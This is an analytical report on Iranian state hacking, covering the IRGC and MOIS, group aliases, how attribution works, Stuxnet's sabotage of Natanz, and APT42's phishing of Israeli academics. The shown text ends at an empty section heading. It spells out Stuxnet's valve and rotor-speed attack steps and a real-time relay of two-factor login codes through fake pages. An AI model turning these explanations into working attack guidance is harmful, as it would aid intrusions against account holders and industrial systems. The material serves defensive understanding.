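# Iranian state hacking of technology companies, universities and researchers

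## The Iranian agencies behind the hacking, and how attacks are attributed

Iran's government has hacked foreign companies, universities and researchers for about two decades. Its operators steal passwords and research, read private correspondence, erase company computers, publish stolen files and tamper with industrial machinery. Two state institutions sponsor most of this work. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) is an ideological military force that answers to the Supreme Leader, Iran's highest authority. The Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS) is the civilian intelligence service. Iran has been at war since 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel began the strikes that killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, whose son Mojtaba now holds the office.

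In *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, Nikita Shah argues that the Iranian state uses hacking to watch and control its own citizens, and as a form of sabotage abroad, alongside propaganda, economic threats and physical attack.

### The ministry and the Guards

Iran's parliament voted to create the Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS) in 1983, merging a post-revolutionary spy agency with informal neighbourhood intelligence units. The Pentagon estimated its strength in 2019 at about 30,000 officers and staff, according to The Iran Primer's *Profiles*, a guide to the country's intelligence agencies. Its main targets are dissidents and ethnic or religious opposition inside Iran, but it also spies on Iranians abroad and on other governments. The president can appoint the minister only with the Supreme Leader's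 support, and the minister answers to both. In September 2022 the United States sanctioned the ministry for directing networks of hackers in espionage and ransomware attacks.

The Guards have no such double line of command, because Iran's president does not directly control the armed forces (Security Art Work, *The Role of Iran's IRGC and MOIS before and during the conflict*, 2026). Their hackers therefore work outside the elected government's authority. Two of the Guards' branches are relevant here.

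The IRGC's Intelligence Organization (IRGC-IO) grew out of a smaller directorate after the mass protests of 2009, which the Guards accused the intelligence ministry of failing to contain. The Supreme Leader chooses its chief. The organization arrests dissidents and dual nationals, monitors Iranians online and tries to counter Western influence, which partly explains why the hackers linked to it target academics, journalists and policy staff.

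In February 2024 the United States sanctioned Hamid Reza Lashgarian, the head of the IRGC's Cyber-Electronic Command (IRGC-CEC), and five other officials. It did so because hackers affiliated with the Guards had broken into Israeli-made industrial controllers and posted images on their screens, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Actors Responsible for Malicious Cyber Activities on Critical Infrastructure*. The command uses private front companies, according to the April 2024 sanctions notice in The Iran Primer's *U.S. Sanctions Iranians Linked to Cyberattacks*.

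The ministry and the IRGC-IO have competed for years. Recorded Future's *Despite Infighting and Volatility, Iran Maintains Aggressive Cyber Operations Structure* judges that by 2020 the IRGC-IO was strong enough to act directly against the ministry's assessments and advice. Ali Younesi, a former minister, complained in 2021 that parallel agencies duplicated the ministry's work and weakened it. Because of this rivalry, two Iranian teams may target the same foreign network without knowing about each other.

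The war has unsettled both institutions. An Israeli strike killed the intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, on 18 March 2026, and the government had named no permanent successor by late November, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran's supreme leader orders intelligence ministry overhaul* (2026). Parliament passed a bill on 29 November that would open the post to candidates without advanced training in Islamic law, but the Guardian Council must still approve it. One published draft would also create two new bodies inside the ministry, whose heads the Supreme Leader would appoint, The Levant Files' *Iran's Intelligence Overhaul* (2026) reports. If that provision survives, the Supreme Leader will have more control over the ministry and the president will have less.

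It is harder to tell how much the strikes reduced the number of hackers. Trellix's *The Iranian Cyber Capability 2026* leaves open which operators are still active and which groups have paused or changed their names. Early in the war, Shah suspected that bombing and Iran's internet blackout had reduced the country's hacking capacity, but thought decentralised command might limit the loss. Hacking did continue, and in June Handala, the best-known public front for MOIS hackers, claimed a new American victim.

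### The basic terms

Many intrusions begin with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to obtain a password or get the recipient to run malicious software. Spear-phishing is phishing written for one chosen target, such as an invitation to a conference on the recipient's own subject. Two-factor authentication adds a second proof of identity to the password, often a short code on the user's phone. It stops a thief who has only the password, but not one who persuades the user to type both the password and the code into a fake login page and then enters them on the real site within seconds. A physical security key prevents this because it works only on the genuine site.

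A stolen login or a flaw in a server gives attackers initial access, the first foothold in a network. They can use it to read email one month and destroy data the next, or hand it to another team. *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape*, a mid-2026 assessment by the security company SentinelOne, treats this flexibility as Iran's most valuable asset in cyberspace. The flexibility also makes motives hard to determine, because an intrusion that began before the war may have been preparation for it or ordinary spying that later became useful.

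A wiper is software, or sometimes only a command, that destroys data so that machines stop working. The attacker cannot restore the data in exchange for a ransom, as a ransomware gang can.

A persona is an invented identity. It may be a fake person, such as a recruiter or journalist, who gains a target's trust over weeks of correspondence, or a fake activist group, with a logo and a website, that claims responsibility for a state agency's attacks. A fake group lets the agency deny its role, publish stolen files and threaten people under another name.

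A programmable logic controller (PLC) is a small computer that runs pumps, valves, cooling and other machinery. It reads its sensors many times a second and uses stored rules to switch equipment on or off. Staff follow the process on a separate display. An intruder can alter the rules to change how a pump runs, or alter only the display to mislead staff about what the pump is doing.

### The groups and their many names

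The table matches groups to sponsors as SentinelOne does, and adds some names from US government advisories. SentinelOne offers these matches as a working guide and does not regard every link as proven.

| Sponsor | Group | Other or overlapping names | Usual mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOIS | Void Manticore | Red Sandstorm, Banished Kitten, Storm-0842; personas Handala, Homeland Justice, Karma | Destroying data, leaking files, intimidation |
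| MOIS | MuddyWater | Seedworm, Mango Sandstorm, Static Kitten, Boggy Serpens | Espionage; gaining access that others can use |
| MOIS (commonly assumed) | OilRig | APT34, Hazel Sandstorm, Evasive Serpens | Long-running espionage in the Middle East |
| MOIS (moderate confidence) | Cavern Manticore | None established | Espionage through IT service providers |
| IRGC-IO | APT42 | Overlaps with Charming Kitten, Mint Sandstorm, Educated Manticore | Phishing of individuals; copying their cloud accounts |
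| IRGC (branch unclear) | Screening Serpens | UNC1549, Smoke Sandstorm, Nimbus Manticore | Espionage through fake job offers |
| IRGC-CEC | CyberAv3ngers | Shahid Kaveh Group, Storm-0784, Bauxite, Hydro Kitten | Attacks on exposed industrial controllers |

The names in the third column overlap but are not exact aliases. Each security company names groups based on the intrusions it sees, mostly on its customers' machines, so two companies may draw the boundaries of roughly the same team differently. According to DeepStrike's *Iranian APT Groups*, Microsoft gives Iranian groups names ending in "Sandstorm" and gives provisional "Storm" numbers to clusters of activity it is still sorting out, while Mandiant, which belongs to Google, numbers its groups. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", the industry's term for a patient and usually state-backed intruder.)

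Security companies differ on how APT42 relates to Charming Kitten. DomainTools' *Threat Intelligence Report APT35 Internal Leak of Hacking Campaigns Against Lebanon Kuwait* treats APT35, Charming Kitten and APT42 as names for a single IRGC-IO cluster, while Mandiant reports only an overlap between APT42 and Charming Kitten. Adding up the victims listed under each name therefore risks counting some of them twice. But if the names are assumed to be identical, one team could be blamed for another's work.

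It can also be unclear which agency sponsors a group. US agencies place the Shahid Kaveh Group under the IRGC-CEC, but DomainTools' *Iran's Intelligence Group 13* describes that group's most active team as taking direction from three IRGC bodies, including the IRGC-IO. Personas are also distinct from the hackers who use them. Handala, for example, is a name that the hacking team Void Manticore uses on a website and could drop at any time.

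### How investigators attribute an attack

Attribution means showing that one team carried out a set of intrusions, and then showing which agency directs that team. Investigators may have strong evidence that a single team was responsible but only weak evidence of which agency directs it.

Technical traces mainly help identify the team behind an attack. Attackers reuse servers, code and working habits, so an analyst who finds the same combination in two networks can infer a common operator. Linking that operator to a sponsor usually takes a chain of similarities. The security company Check Point ties Cavern Manticore to MOIS because its tools and methods overlap with those of MuddyWater and another group, Lyceum. SentinelOne has moderate confidence in the link because public corroboration is limited. Teams can also share, buy or copy tools, so a match in code alone is weaker evidence than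 a match in code, servers and targets together.

Law enforcement can obtain evidence that companies cannot. In March 2026 the Justice Department seized four web domains belonging to Handala, Homeland Justice and Karma. The FBI had connected the sites through shared pages for leaked data, ranges of Iranian internet addresses and a common method, in which the hackers carried out a destructive attack and then published what they had stolen. This kind of seizure requires a sworn affidavit, which in principle lets outsiders examine the reasoning, but JNS's *US Justice Department seizes four websites tied to Iranian hacking targeting Israelis* notes that the published affidavit is "heavily redacted".

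Indictments go further and name individuals. But American prosecutors need only convince a grand jury that there is probable cause. Defendants who stay in Iran never come to trial, so no defence lawyer tests the evidence. Governments can impose sanctions without going to court.

Leaked internal files can be the most direct evidence because they document the organisation itself, not just the traces its attacks leave. The files that DomainTools analysed include campaign reports with supervisors' comments and attendance logs from a shared workplace, which look like the records of a salaried organisation rather than a group of volunteers. However, whoever leaks files chooses which ones to release and may have altered some of them.

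Almost everyone who publishes an attribution has an interest in it. Security companies sell protection, and alarming reports help them sell it. SentinelOne's judgement that the Iranian threat is "quieter than the public narrative" deserves some extra weight because it runs against the company's commercial interest. The United States and Israel are parties to the war, and a force from the U.S. military's Cyber Command co-wrote the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), the main American warning about attacks on industrial equipment. Iran denies most charges. When a British parliamentary committee published a report on Iranian threats in July 2025, the Iranian embassy in London called it "biased, political and baseless", according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran rejects British parliament security allegations as 'baseless'*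 (2025). Such denials carry little information, because a government would issue them whether or not the charges were true.

These interests are a reason to treat the attributions with care, but hardly a reason to dismiss the whole record. Some of the central attributions predate the war and come from more than one source. American and British agencies identified MuddyWater as a "subordinate element" of MOIS in a joint advisory of February 2022, which is on U.S. Cyber Command's website. Microsoft blamed MOIS that year for a cyberattack on Albania's government, and in 2026 the Justice Department also tied MOIS to Homeland Justice, the site that had published stolen Albanian documents.

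Careful attributions also claim no more than the evidence supports. The American agencies attribute the 2026 attacks on industrial controllers only to an "Iranian-affiliated" group. They mention CyberAv3ngers, which they place under the IRGC-CEC, only in connection with similar attacks that began in November 2023. Many news reports conflate the two. The word "Iranian" can also cover several relationships with the state. Someone who sells a stolen login to a state team, for example, does not become part of that team by doing so. SentinelOne separates state-run personas from sympathisers who may coordinate with the state or repeat its claims, and from opportunists who want attention or money.

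### Claim, confirmation and finding

The public learns about an attack from the attacker, the victim or a government. Each knows different things and has different reasons to slant its account. The accounts of the 11 March 2026 attack on Stryker, an American medical technology company, show how much the three can differ.

Handala claimed the attack and published figures for the devices it said it had wiped and the data it said it had taken. Stryker confirmed a worldwide disruption of its Microsoft systems that affected ordering, manufacturing and shipping, but it did not name Handala as the attacker or confirm the figures. The Justice Department stated that MOIS controlled the website on which Handala had claimed the attack. By SentinelOne's reading, the disruption is established and the government has tied the claim to the ministry, but the figures come only from Handala.

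The hackers behind a persona gain from exaggeration because much of the damage they intend is fear and embarrassment. They can publish a victim list or a countdown before the victim's own staff know what they have lost, and the claims then spread as others repeat them. Shah criticises press coverage for overstating the effects of such attacks, but she also writes of attacks "wiping tens of thousands of devices" and includes Stryker among her brief examples. Stryker had not confirmed that scale.

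Victims are better placed to know what was damaged, but they learn it slowly and have customers and shareholders to reassure. Stryker first said it had found no malware, but later said the intruder had used a malicious file to run commands and hide activity, though the file could not spread. A government can draw on unpublished intelligence, so its finding on who was responsible is the most authoritative, but often the hardest to check.

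Claims about attacks on industrial equipment need careful checking, because a screenshot of a control panel can be mistaken for proof that the hacker controlled the equipment. SentinelOne proposes six questions, each requiring more evidence than the last: is the system the one the attacker names, could the intruder see its interface, could they log in and query it, could they change a setting, did the change affect the industrial process, and did physical harm follow? In June, Handala hacked the California Water Service and said it could have cut off the water supply. The files it published supported access to billing data and a positioning system used by field crews, and the utility's preliminary findings showed no known disruption to water or billing. The published evidence indicated that the hackers had entered the company's computers, but not that they could control the water supply.

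## Sabotage, war and the timing of Iranian attacks

Iran suffered a destructive cyberattack before it carried out a large one of its own. From about 2007, malware later named Stuxnet interfered with uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Antivirus researchers discovered it in 2010. The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015) summarises New York Times reporting that the United States and Israel released it together. Many analysts trace Iran's offensive hacking to Stuxnet and explain the country's later attacks as responses to sanctions, assassinations and airstrikes, but the timing of the attacks supports only part of this account.

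### What Stuxnet did to the centrifuges

A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas at high speed inside a thin rotor. The model at Natanz, the IR-1, was based on an old European design stolen by the Pakistani nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan. Its rotors broke so often that Iran needed a protection system to keep the plant running. Engineers grouped the machines into cascades of 164, divided into 15 stages, and gave every centrifuge valves that could cut it off if it began to vibrate. When several machines in one stage shut down, the gas pressure rose, so each stage also had an exhaust valve to release the excess.

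The first version of Stuxnet used these valves to damage the rotors. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, worked out the sequence from the code and from what he could learn of the plant's design:

1. The malware installed itself on the Siemens controllers that ran the valves, between the sensors and Iran's own control program.
2. It waited for a rare combination of conditions in the plant. Then it recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so that the operators' screens and alarms showed nothing unusual.
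3. It closed the valves at both ends of the cascade. Gas kept flowing in but could not get out.
4. It kept the exhaust valves shut, probably by falsifying the calibration of the pressure sensors so that any pressure registered as normal.
5. The pressure rose and strained the rotors. The malware monitored the machines and stopped before the gas turned solid, which would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges at once and made the cause easy to find.

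Langner infers that the attackers wanted rotors to wear out early, in a way that Iran's engineers would mistake for their usual trouble. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) reports that this version was apparently active by late 2007 and closed valves in six of the 18 cascades in one section of the plant.

A second version, from 2009, changed the speed of the rotors instead. They normally turned at about 63,000 revolutions per minute. The malware raised the target speed to 84,600 for 15 minutes, waited about 27 days, lowered it to 120 and raised it again over 50 minutes, and then repeated the cycle. The top speed was close to the aluminium tube's limit, but Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, calculated that at the programmed rate of acceleration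 the rotors would not reach that speed within 15 minutes. They could still break while speeding up, because a rotor vibrates violently at certain speeds. The slowdown could break them in the same way, by forcing them back through those speeds.

Langner found that only the valve attack used the faked sensor recording, though popular accounts usually say it hid the speed changes. The speed attack suspended Iran's control program, so any display would have kept showing the last speeds stored in memory.

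Someone had to carry the first version to an engineer's computer, for example in a configuration file on a USB stick. The second copied itself across local networks and USB sticks. It used stolen certificates to look like legitimate software and exploited several Windows flaws that Microsoft did not yet know about. These methods helped it spread but also made it easier to notice, and VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian company, found it in 2010.

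The usual estimate of the damage is about 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues inferred this from Iran's replacement of roughly that number in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692, and from international inspectors' reports, which showed 11 of the 18 cascades in one section disconnected by February 2010. They called their assessment preliminary. A batch of badly made parts could also have caused the failures, and they could not confirm that Natanz used the motor-control equipment that the malware targeted. The Institute for Science and International Security (2011), where they worked, later stated without these caveats that Stuxnet had destroyed about 1,000 machines. Langner remained unsure because nobody outside Iran knows how many controllers the malware infected. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, Iran's president at the time, admitted only to problems with "a limited number of our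 centrifuges".

Even if the higher estimate is right, Stuxnet did not stop enrichment. Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) reported that Iran's output of low-enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, and that the country kept adding to its stockpile.

### Flame and the wiping of the oil ministry

In late April 2012 a different piece of malware, which the press called Wiper, erased computers at Iran's oil ministry and the National Iranian Oil Company. Kaspersky's *What was that Wiper thing?* reconstructs the attack from images of ruined hard drives. Wiper first targeted files of chosen types, such as documents, databases and archives, then whole folders and any attached USB drives, and finally the disk itself. Overwriting a large disk takes hours, so the malware destroyed the beginning of each file and often left part of the rest. On one disk it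 damaged more than three-quarters of the contents. It also erased itself so thoroughly that Kaspersky never recovered a copy.

While looking for Wiper, Kaspersky's researchers noticed an odd file name on an unusually large number of machines. The file name led them to Flame, a spying tool that had been in use for four or five years. The Intercept attributes Flame to Israel. Kaspersky found nothing destructive in Flame and concluded that Wiper was a separate program, though the two are easy to confuse because the wiping led to Flame's discovery.

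It is less certain who wiped the ministry's computers. *Iran's Cyber Threat*, a 2018 Carnegie Endowment study by Anderson and Sadjadpour, cites reports that Israel acted alone. Kaspersky found file names that resembled those of malware related to Stuxnet, but did not consider this proof. Its researchers also pointed out that if the same people ran both programs, they gave away a valuable spying operation just to destroy some computers.

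### Did these attacks create Iran's programme?

The document most often cited as evidence of a link is a top-secret NSA memo of 12 April 2013, *Iran- Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ*, which Edward Snowden leaked. It prepared the director of the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, for a meeting with its British counterpart. The memo states that Iran, having suffered the April 2012 attack on its oil industry, had shown "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others". Its example is the wiping of tens of thousands of computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in August 2012.

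That is good evidence that Iran copied an idea. Both attacks erased the computers of a national oil industry, and Kaspersky also listed Shamoon, the malware used against Aramco, as a possible imitation of Wiper. The evidence that Iran learned its technique from captured foreign code is much weaker, because the memo does not compare the two programs or mention Stuxnet by name. The Intercept went further than the NSA when it wrote that Iran had become a much more formidable force by learning from the viruses injected into its systems.

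Iranian hacking is also older than the discovery of Stuxnet. Anderson and Sadjadpour find little sign of state-aligned activity before 2007, but the earliest known malware of Magic Kitten, a group with apparent ties to the intelligence ministry, dates from that year. The group spied mainly on Iranians and on Iran's regional rivals. According to *Iran's Emergence as a Cyber Power* (Shafa, 2014), the Revolutionary Guards had proposed a cyber army in 2005 to deal with internal threats, and sought hackers partly through blackmail. During the mass protests after the disputed election of June 2009, hackers loyal to the government flooded its critics' websites with traffic and sent activists malware disguised as protest plans. In December 2009 a group calling itself the Iranian Cyber Army began defacing opposition and foreign sites. Iran did not yet know about Stuxnet when any of this happened,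 so fear of its own citizens better explains how the programme began.

Iran created new institutions and increased its cyber spending after Stuxnet. In March 2012 Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei created a Supreme Council of Cyberspace to oversee the defence of Iran's networks and develop ways of attacking others. The wiping attack on the oil ministry came a month later, so it cannot have prompted this. The figures for spending are poor. A widely repeated claim is that Iran raised its spending from $76 million a year to at least $1 billion in late 2011, but Shafa's source for it is a blog post by a training company. The published budget for cyber security was far smaller. Global Voices' *Internet in Iran* (2015) puts it at $3.4 million when President Hassan Rouhani took office and $19.8 million in the budget for the year ahead, a thirteenfold rise in rials but less than sixfold in dollars.

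A "cyber" budget line doesn't necessarily pay for hacking, either. The Record's *Iran updates budget to allocate $71.4 million to 'cyberspace' operations* describes a later increase that went entirely to the state broadcaster and an Islamic propaganda body. None of these sums separates out what Iran spends on breaking into foreign networks.

INSS (2024), an Israeli security think tank, writes that Stuxnet shocked Iran and made it speed up work on capabilities that were "then only nascent". That fits the dates better than the stronger claim that foreign sabotage created those capabilities. The larger change after 2010 was that a programme that had mostly watched and harassed Iranians began to attack foreign economies.

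### The flooding of American bank websites

The first sustained attack of this kind on the United States was a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack on its banks. In a DDoS attack, many machines send a website so much traffic that customers cannot reach it, but accounts are not opened or balances changed. According to Anderson and Sadjadpour, a few young Iranian computer experts broke into thousands of websites that ran vulnerable software and combined their bandwidth. The traffic was among the heaviest then known and made some of the banks' software fail in ways nobody had predicted. Although the method required little skill, Anderson and Sadjadpour put the damage at hundreds of millions of dollars.

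The NSA dated the start of the series of attacks to August 2012, and by April 2013 it was in its third phase. Intercepted communications indicated that Iran was retaliating for "Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector" and that senior Iranian officials were aware of the attacks. Most claims of Iranian retaliation are based on timing alone, but here American spies had evidence of the motive itself. The officials' awareness does not establish that they ordered the attacks, however, and the NSA's phrase could cover sanctions as well as sabotage. Iran's foreign ministry responded that a government that had attacked Iranian nuclear sites was in no position to make the accusation.

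### Seven crises and a ceasefire

The table sets later crises beside those of 2012. "Delay" is the time from the trigger to the first notable response.

| Trigger | Iranian response | Delay | Confirmed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and sabotage, 2012 | Wiping of Saudi Aramco; flooding of US bank websites | About four months after the oil ministry wiping | Data lost on tens of thousands of Aramco computers; bank websites disrupted |
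| Nuclear deal, July 2015 | Fewer disruptive attacks; spying continued | Gradual | A lull for the United States, but not for Saudi Arabia |
| US withdrawal from the deal, May 2018 | No particular attack firmly tied to it | Unknown | None established |
| US killing of General Qassem Soleimani, January 2020 | Retaliation by cyber means, details unclear | Unknown | None established |
| Gaza war, from October 2023 | More attacks by ministry groups; break-ins to Israeli-made industrial controllers | Weeks | Political images on controller screens |
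| Israel–Iran war, 13–24 June 2025 | Website flooding, hijacked cameras, AI-made propaganda | Days | Truth Social briefly offline; little else |
| US and Israeli strikes, 28 February 2026 | Website flooding, spyware, data wiping, tampering with industrial controllers | Same day for activist groups; 11 days for Stryker | Stryker's ordering, manufacturing and shipping disrupted; mostly local effects elsewhere |
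| Ceasefire of 7 April 2026 and later tension | Hacking continued, including California Water Service in June | No clear pause | Theft of company data; no known disruption of water |

INSS describes much of Iran's cyber activity as reactive, which fits sabotage better than spying. Anderson and Sadjadpour judge that espionage has always been the main purpose of Iranian operations, while disruptive attacks have mostly been tit-for-tat exchanges during conflicts. But spying can also intensify under pressure. The Cipher Brief's *Tehran's Path into Cyber Warfare* reports that it did so between 2012 and 2014, when sanctions were harshest.

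The table shows a drop in attacks after the 2015 deal, which suggests that Tehran can hold its hackers back when it has a reason to. This restraint did not extend to Saudi Arabia, with which Iran was quarrelling in the same period. In January 2017 a new round of Shamoon attacks hit 15 Saudi organisations.

The evidence for 2018 and 2020 is much thinner. *Iranian cyber-activities in the context of regional rivalries and international tensions* (2019), a study from ETH Zurich, describes Iranian groups as regularly involved in destructive activity, which is a standing pattern rather than a response to the American withdrawal in 2018. After Soleimani's death, a former deputy commander of U.S. Cyber Command told Congress that Iran sees hacking as a "low cost" way to retaliate, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. The testimony explains why Iran might respond this way but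 does not identify an attack.

Attacks by MuddyWater and other groups under the intelligence ministry increased after the Gaza war began in October 2023. The targets included Turkey, Algeria, Italy and Egypt as well as Israel. The war could explain the increase, but Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, attributed it to a larger ministry budget, which also fits the timing.

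### Attacks on Iran between the crises

A table of triggers and responses also leaves out most of what Iran's enemies do to the country. The best-known attacker is Predatory Sparrow, a group with links to Israel. *Digital frontlines* (Khorrami, 2025) connects the group to a 2022 attack that had physical effects on a steel plant in Khuzestan province, and to one that crippled the country's fuel distribution in 2023. During the June 2025 war, Predatory Sparrow disabled Bank Sepah. Within the same two days, someone stole $90 million from Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Khorrami describes that theft as unclaimed in one place and attributes it to Predatory Sparrow in another.

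Iran has complained of many other attacks. In 2012 alone, it alleged further disruption at its central bank, its culture ministry and its offshore drilling platforms. When hostile acts are this frequent, almost any Iranian operation will come soon after one. Timing alone is therefore weak evidence of retaliation. Stronger evidence would include intercepts like the NSA's in the bank case, or a choice of victim that makes sense only as retaliation.

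In November 2026, a failure in the air traffic control system grounded flights across the United States, and several large banks had online outages within days of each other. Many people suspected a coordinated attack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the authorities had found no evidence of one, and officials blamed upgrades to ageing systems, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Homeland Security chief*.

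### New operations, or access already held

MuddyWater was inside American networks in early February 2026, weeks before the first strikes. Nikita Shah, writing for CSIS, also noted evidence of intelligence ministry hackers embedded in US and Israeli companies. Shah argues that advanced destructive attacks take months or longer to prepare because attackers must tailor them to the target. If so, a state that wants to do serious damage in the first weeks of a war must rely largely on networks it has already entered.

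Iran's hackers may have entered those networks only to spy, so their earlier access does not mean that Iran foresaw the war. A fast attack also does not prove that the attackers had access before the war. The attack on Stryker came 11 days after the first strikes, which is long enough to steal an administrator's password without earlier access. Investigators need the date of the first intrusion to know whether a particular victim was breached before the war, and companies seldom publish that date.

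Other kinds of attack need no foothold, and war does produce new activity of this kind. On 28 February, the day of the strikes, organisers set up a Telegram channel called the Electronic Operations Room, which coordinated more than 50 activist cells, according to Cyble's *The Tripartite Cyber War*. A month later, the security company DigiCert had counted nearly 5,800 attacks by almost 50 groups with ties to Iran, according to Klepper's (2026) Associated Press report, *‘There are a lot more attacks happening that aren’t being reported’*. Most of the attacks did little harm. Such counts depend heavily on what the company includes. About a fifth of the incidents Cyble counted from June 2025 to April 2026 were threats and announcements.

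As Israelis ran for shelter from an Iranian missile strike in March 2026, some received a text message with a link to what looked like information about bomb shelters. The link installed spyware that gave hackers access to the phone's camera, location and data. Gil Messing of Check Point told Klepper that he knew of no earlier case in which hackers had synchronised such messages with a missile strike. Hackers had used fake apps before, but this timing required them to know when the missiles would be launched.

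The war thus appears to have brought out many low-skill attackers almost at once, and to have given Iran's professional hackers a reason to use access that they might otherwise have kept for spying. A ceasefire reverses only the second effect, and perhaps not for long. When the United States and Iran agreed on a provisional two-week truce on 7 April, Cyble relayed experts' warnings that Iranian groups would use the lull to break into American defence contractors and data centres. Fewer visible attacks after a truce could mean that the hackers are holding back or that they have gone back to collecting access.

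The attacks continued after the truce. On 18 November the US Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress in written testimony that Iran and groups it backs had targeted American transport, health care, water, energy and finance since February. He added that the earlier incidents had mostly caused limited, local disruption through badly secured industrial equipment. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told the same hearing that Iranian threats to Americans had grown substantially, though he was speaking mainly about plots to kill people.

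### Whether any of this affects the course of a war

Shah thinks hacking gives a country at war a small extra advantage, and that its value for Iran is mainly symbolic. On this view, it shows that Iran can still reach its enemies, and it tires out a public that may already dislike the war. Missiles do more damage and take less time to prepare. An advanced cyber weapon also loses much of its value once defenders have seen it.

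The June 2025 war supports the argument in Iran's case. Khorrami reports that the number of attacks rose by more than 700 per cent while their effects stayed modest. Mullin's testimony about 2026, eight months after Shah wrote, also supports it, but as the official responsible for protecting those systems, he had some reason to play down the damage.

Khorrami credits Israeli cyberattacks in 2025 with disrupting Iranian command structures and shaking public confidence, but they accompanied a bombing campaign, so it is hard to say how much they added. Iran hijacked Israeli security cameras to look for bomb damage and adjust its aim, but Khorrami gives no measure of whether this made its missiles more accurate. Stuxnet took far more skill and preparation than any Iranian cyberattack, and Anderson and Sadjadpour estimate that it delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a year or so. Israel and the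 United States still bombed Natanz and other nuclear sites in June 2025.

Iran can achieve what it wants from these attacks without changing the course of a war. An attack that stops a company's production for a week punishes the company for its government's policy, whatever happens at the front. Shah also acknowledges that the conflict could still lead to a high-impact cyberattack that the Trump administration considers an escalation.

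## Password phishing of academics, think tanks and policy staff

APT42, the group linked to the IRGC's Intelligence Organization, spies on people who study Iran or shape policy towards it, mainly by tricking them into giving up their email passwords. A scholar's mailbox can hold unpublished drafts, travel plans, private opinions and the names of contacts inside Iran, and hackers with a stolen login can read all of it without using malware. By 2022 Mandiant had confirmed more than 30 APT42 operations, including password theft, surveillance and malware, according to Security Affairs' *Iran-linked APT42 is behind over 30 espionage attacks*.

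Check Point Research's *Iranian Educated Manticore Targets Leading Tech Academics* (2025) describes in unusual detail how hackers approached Israeli computer scientists in a June 2025 campaign and how their fake login page worked. Educated Manticore overlaps with APT42, and other investigations of APT42 explain more about how the group prepares and what it does with a stolen account.

### Choosing a target and an identity

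The operators first use marketing and social media tools to find a target's personal email address, which may lack the protections that an employer imposes, according to Google's *Iranian backed group steps up phishing campaigns against Israel, U.S* (2024). They then try to log in or request a password recovery, which can reveal which second proof of identity the account uses, such as a texted code or a prompt on the owner's phone, and they prepare a false page to match. They also find out where the target is, so that their own login appears to come from there.

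To win a target's trust, the hackers often use a real person's name. From April 2024 APT42 posed as researchers at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, a think tank, using addresses that did not belong to it. *Uncharmed* (Rozmann, Koksal and colleagues, 2024), Mandiant's study of the group, describes web addresses that differed from real ones by a single character. In "aspenlnstitute", for example, a lower-case L replaces the I of the Aspen Institute. In November 2023 APT42 targeted a nuclear physics professor at a major Israeli university with a link that contained the university's initials and imitated a Microsoft login address.

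### The approach to Israeli computer scientists

In mid-June 2025, as Israel and Iran exchanged strikes, hackers posing as fictitious employees of cybersecurity companies wrote to leading computer science and security experts at Israeli universities. One email was so formal and free of errors that Check Point Research suspected the hackers had used AI to write it. However, it came from "Sarah Novominski" while the account belonged to "Sara Noviminski", and some recipients noticed this kind of mismatch.

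The first message never contained a link, so mail filters had nothing malicious to detect and the target only had to reply. The operators answered quickly and steered the conversation towards an online meeting. Some of these exchanges took place on WhatsApp, which an employer's email filters do not cover. One WhatsApp message cited the tension with Iran as a reason to meet urgently and proposed meeting in person in Tel Aviv. The proposal may have been meant to get the target to agree quickly to an online meeting, but Check Point Research did not rule out a physical threat, given Iran's past operations.

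Before sending the link, the operators asked for the target's email address. The fake login page then showed the address already filled in, as a real Google page often does. Some invitations led first to a page on Google Sites, Google's website builder, so the link began with a real Google address. That page was little more than a picture of a Google Meet invitation, and clicking on it opened the fake login page on another site.

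Two targets became wary at this point. One wanted to use a genuine meeting link, but the operators insisted on their own. The other refused to go on because the link led to a password prompt.

Check Point Research traced more than 130 web domains to the wider phishing operation, most registered since January 2025. If one is blocked, the operators can switch to another. The company published no count of the people approached or compromised in June. Its companion post, *Educated Manticore Reemerges*, calls the campaign global, but the targets it describes are in Israel.

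### Relaying the code in real time

The false page could imitate most of the steps that Google uses to check a login. This allowed the operators to log in to the real account while the victim was still typing:

1. The victim opens a personal link, and the page alerts the operators' server.
2. The victim types the password. The page sends it to the operators, who enter it on Google's real site.
3. Google asks for a second proof. The operators make the false page display the same request, which might be for a texted code, a code from an authenticator app or a tap on the phone.
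4. The victim complies, believing that this completes their own login. The operators enter the code before it expires, or benefit directly from the tap, and Google lets them in.

The relay works because a login code contains no information about where it was typed, so Google can check that the code is correct and recent, but not whether its owner first entered it on another website.

Timing matters because such codes soon expire. The page kept a live connection to the operators' server, so they could move the victim to a different screen at any moment. It also sent them each keystroke as the victim typed, so someone who entered a password and then closed the page without pressing the button had already given the password away. The page did not record anything typed elsewhere on the computer.

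APT42 has other ways to get past two-factor authentication. In one intrusion that Rozmann and colleagues investigated, a fake page failed to capture the victim's code. The operators then successfully logged in by entering the stolen password on the real service, which sent approval requests to the victim.

### Inside the stolen account

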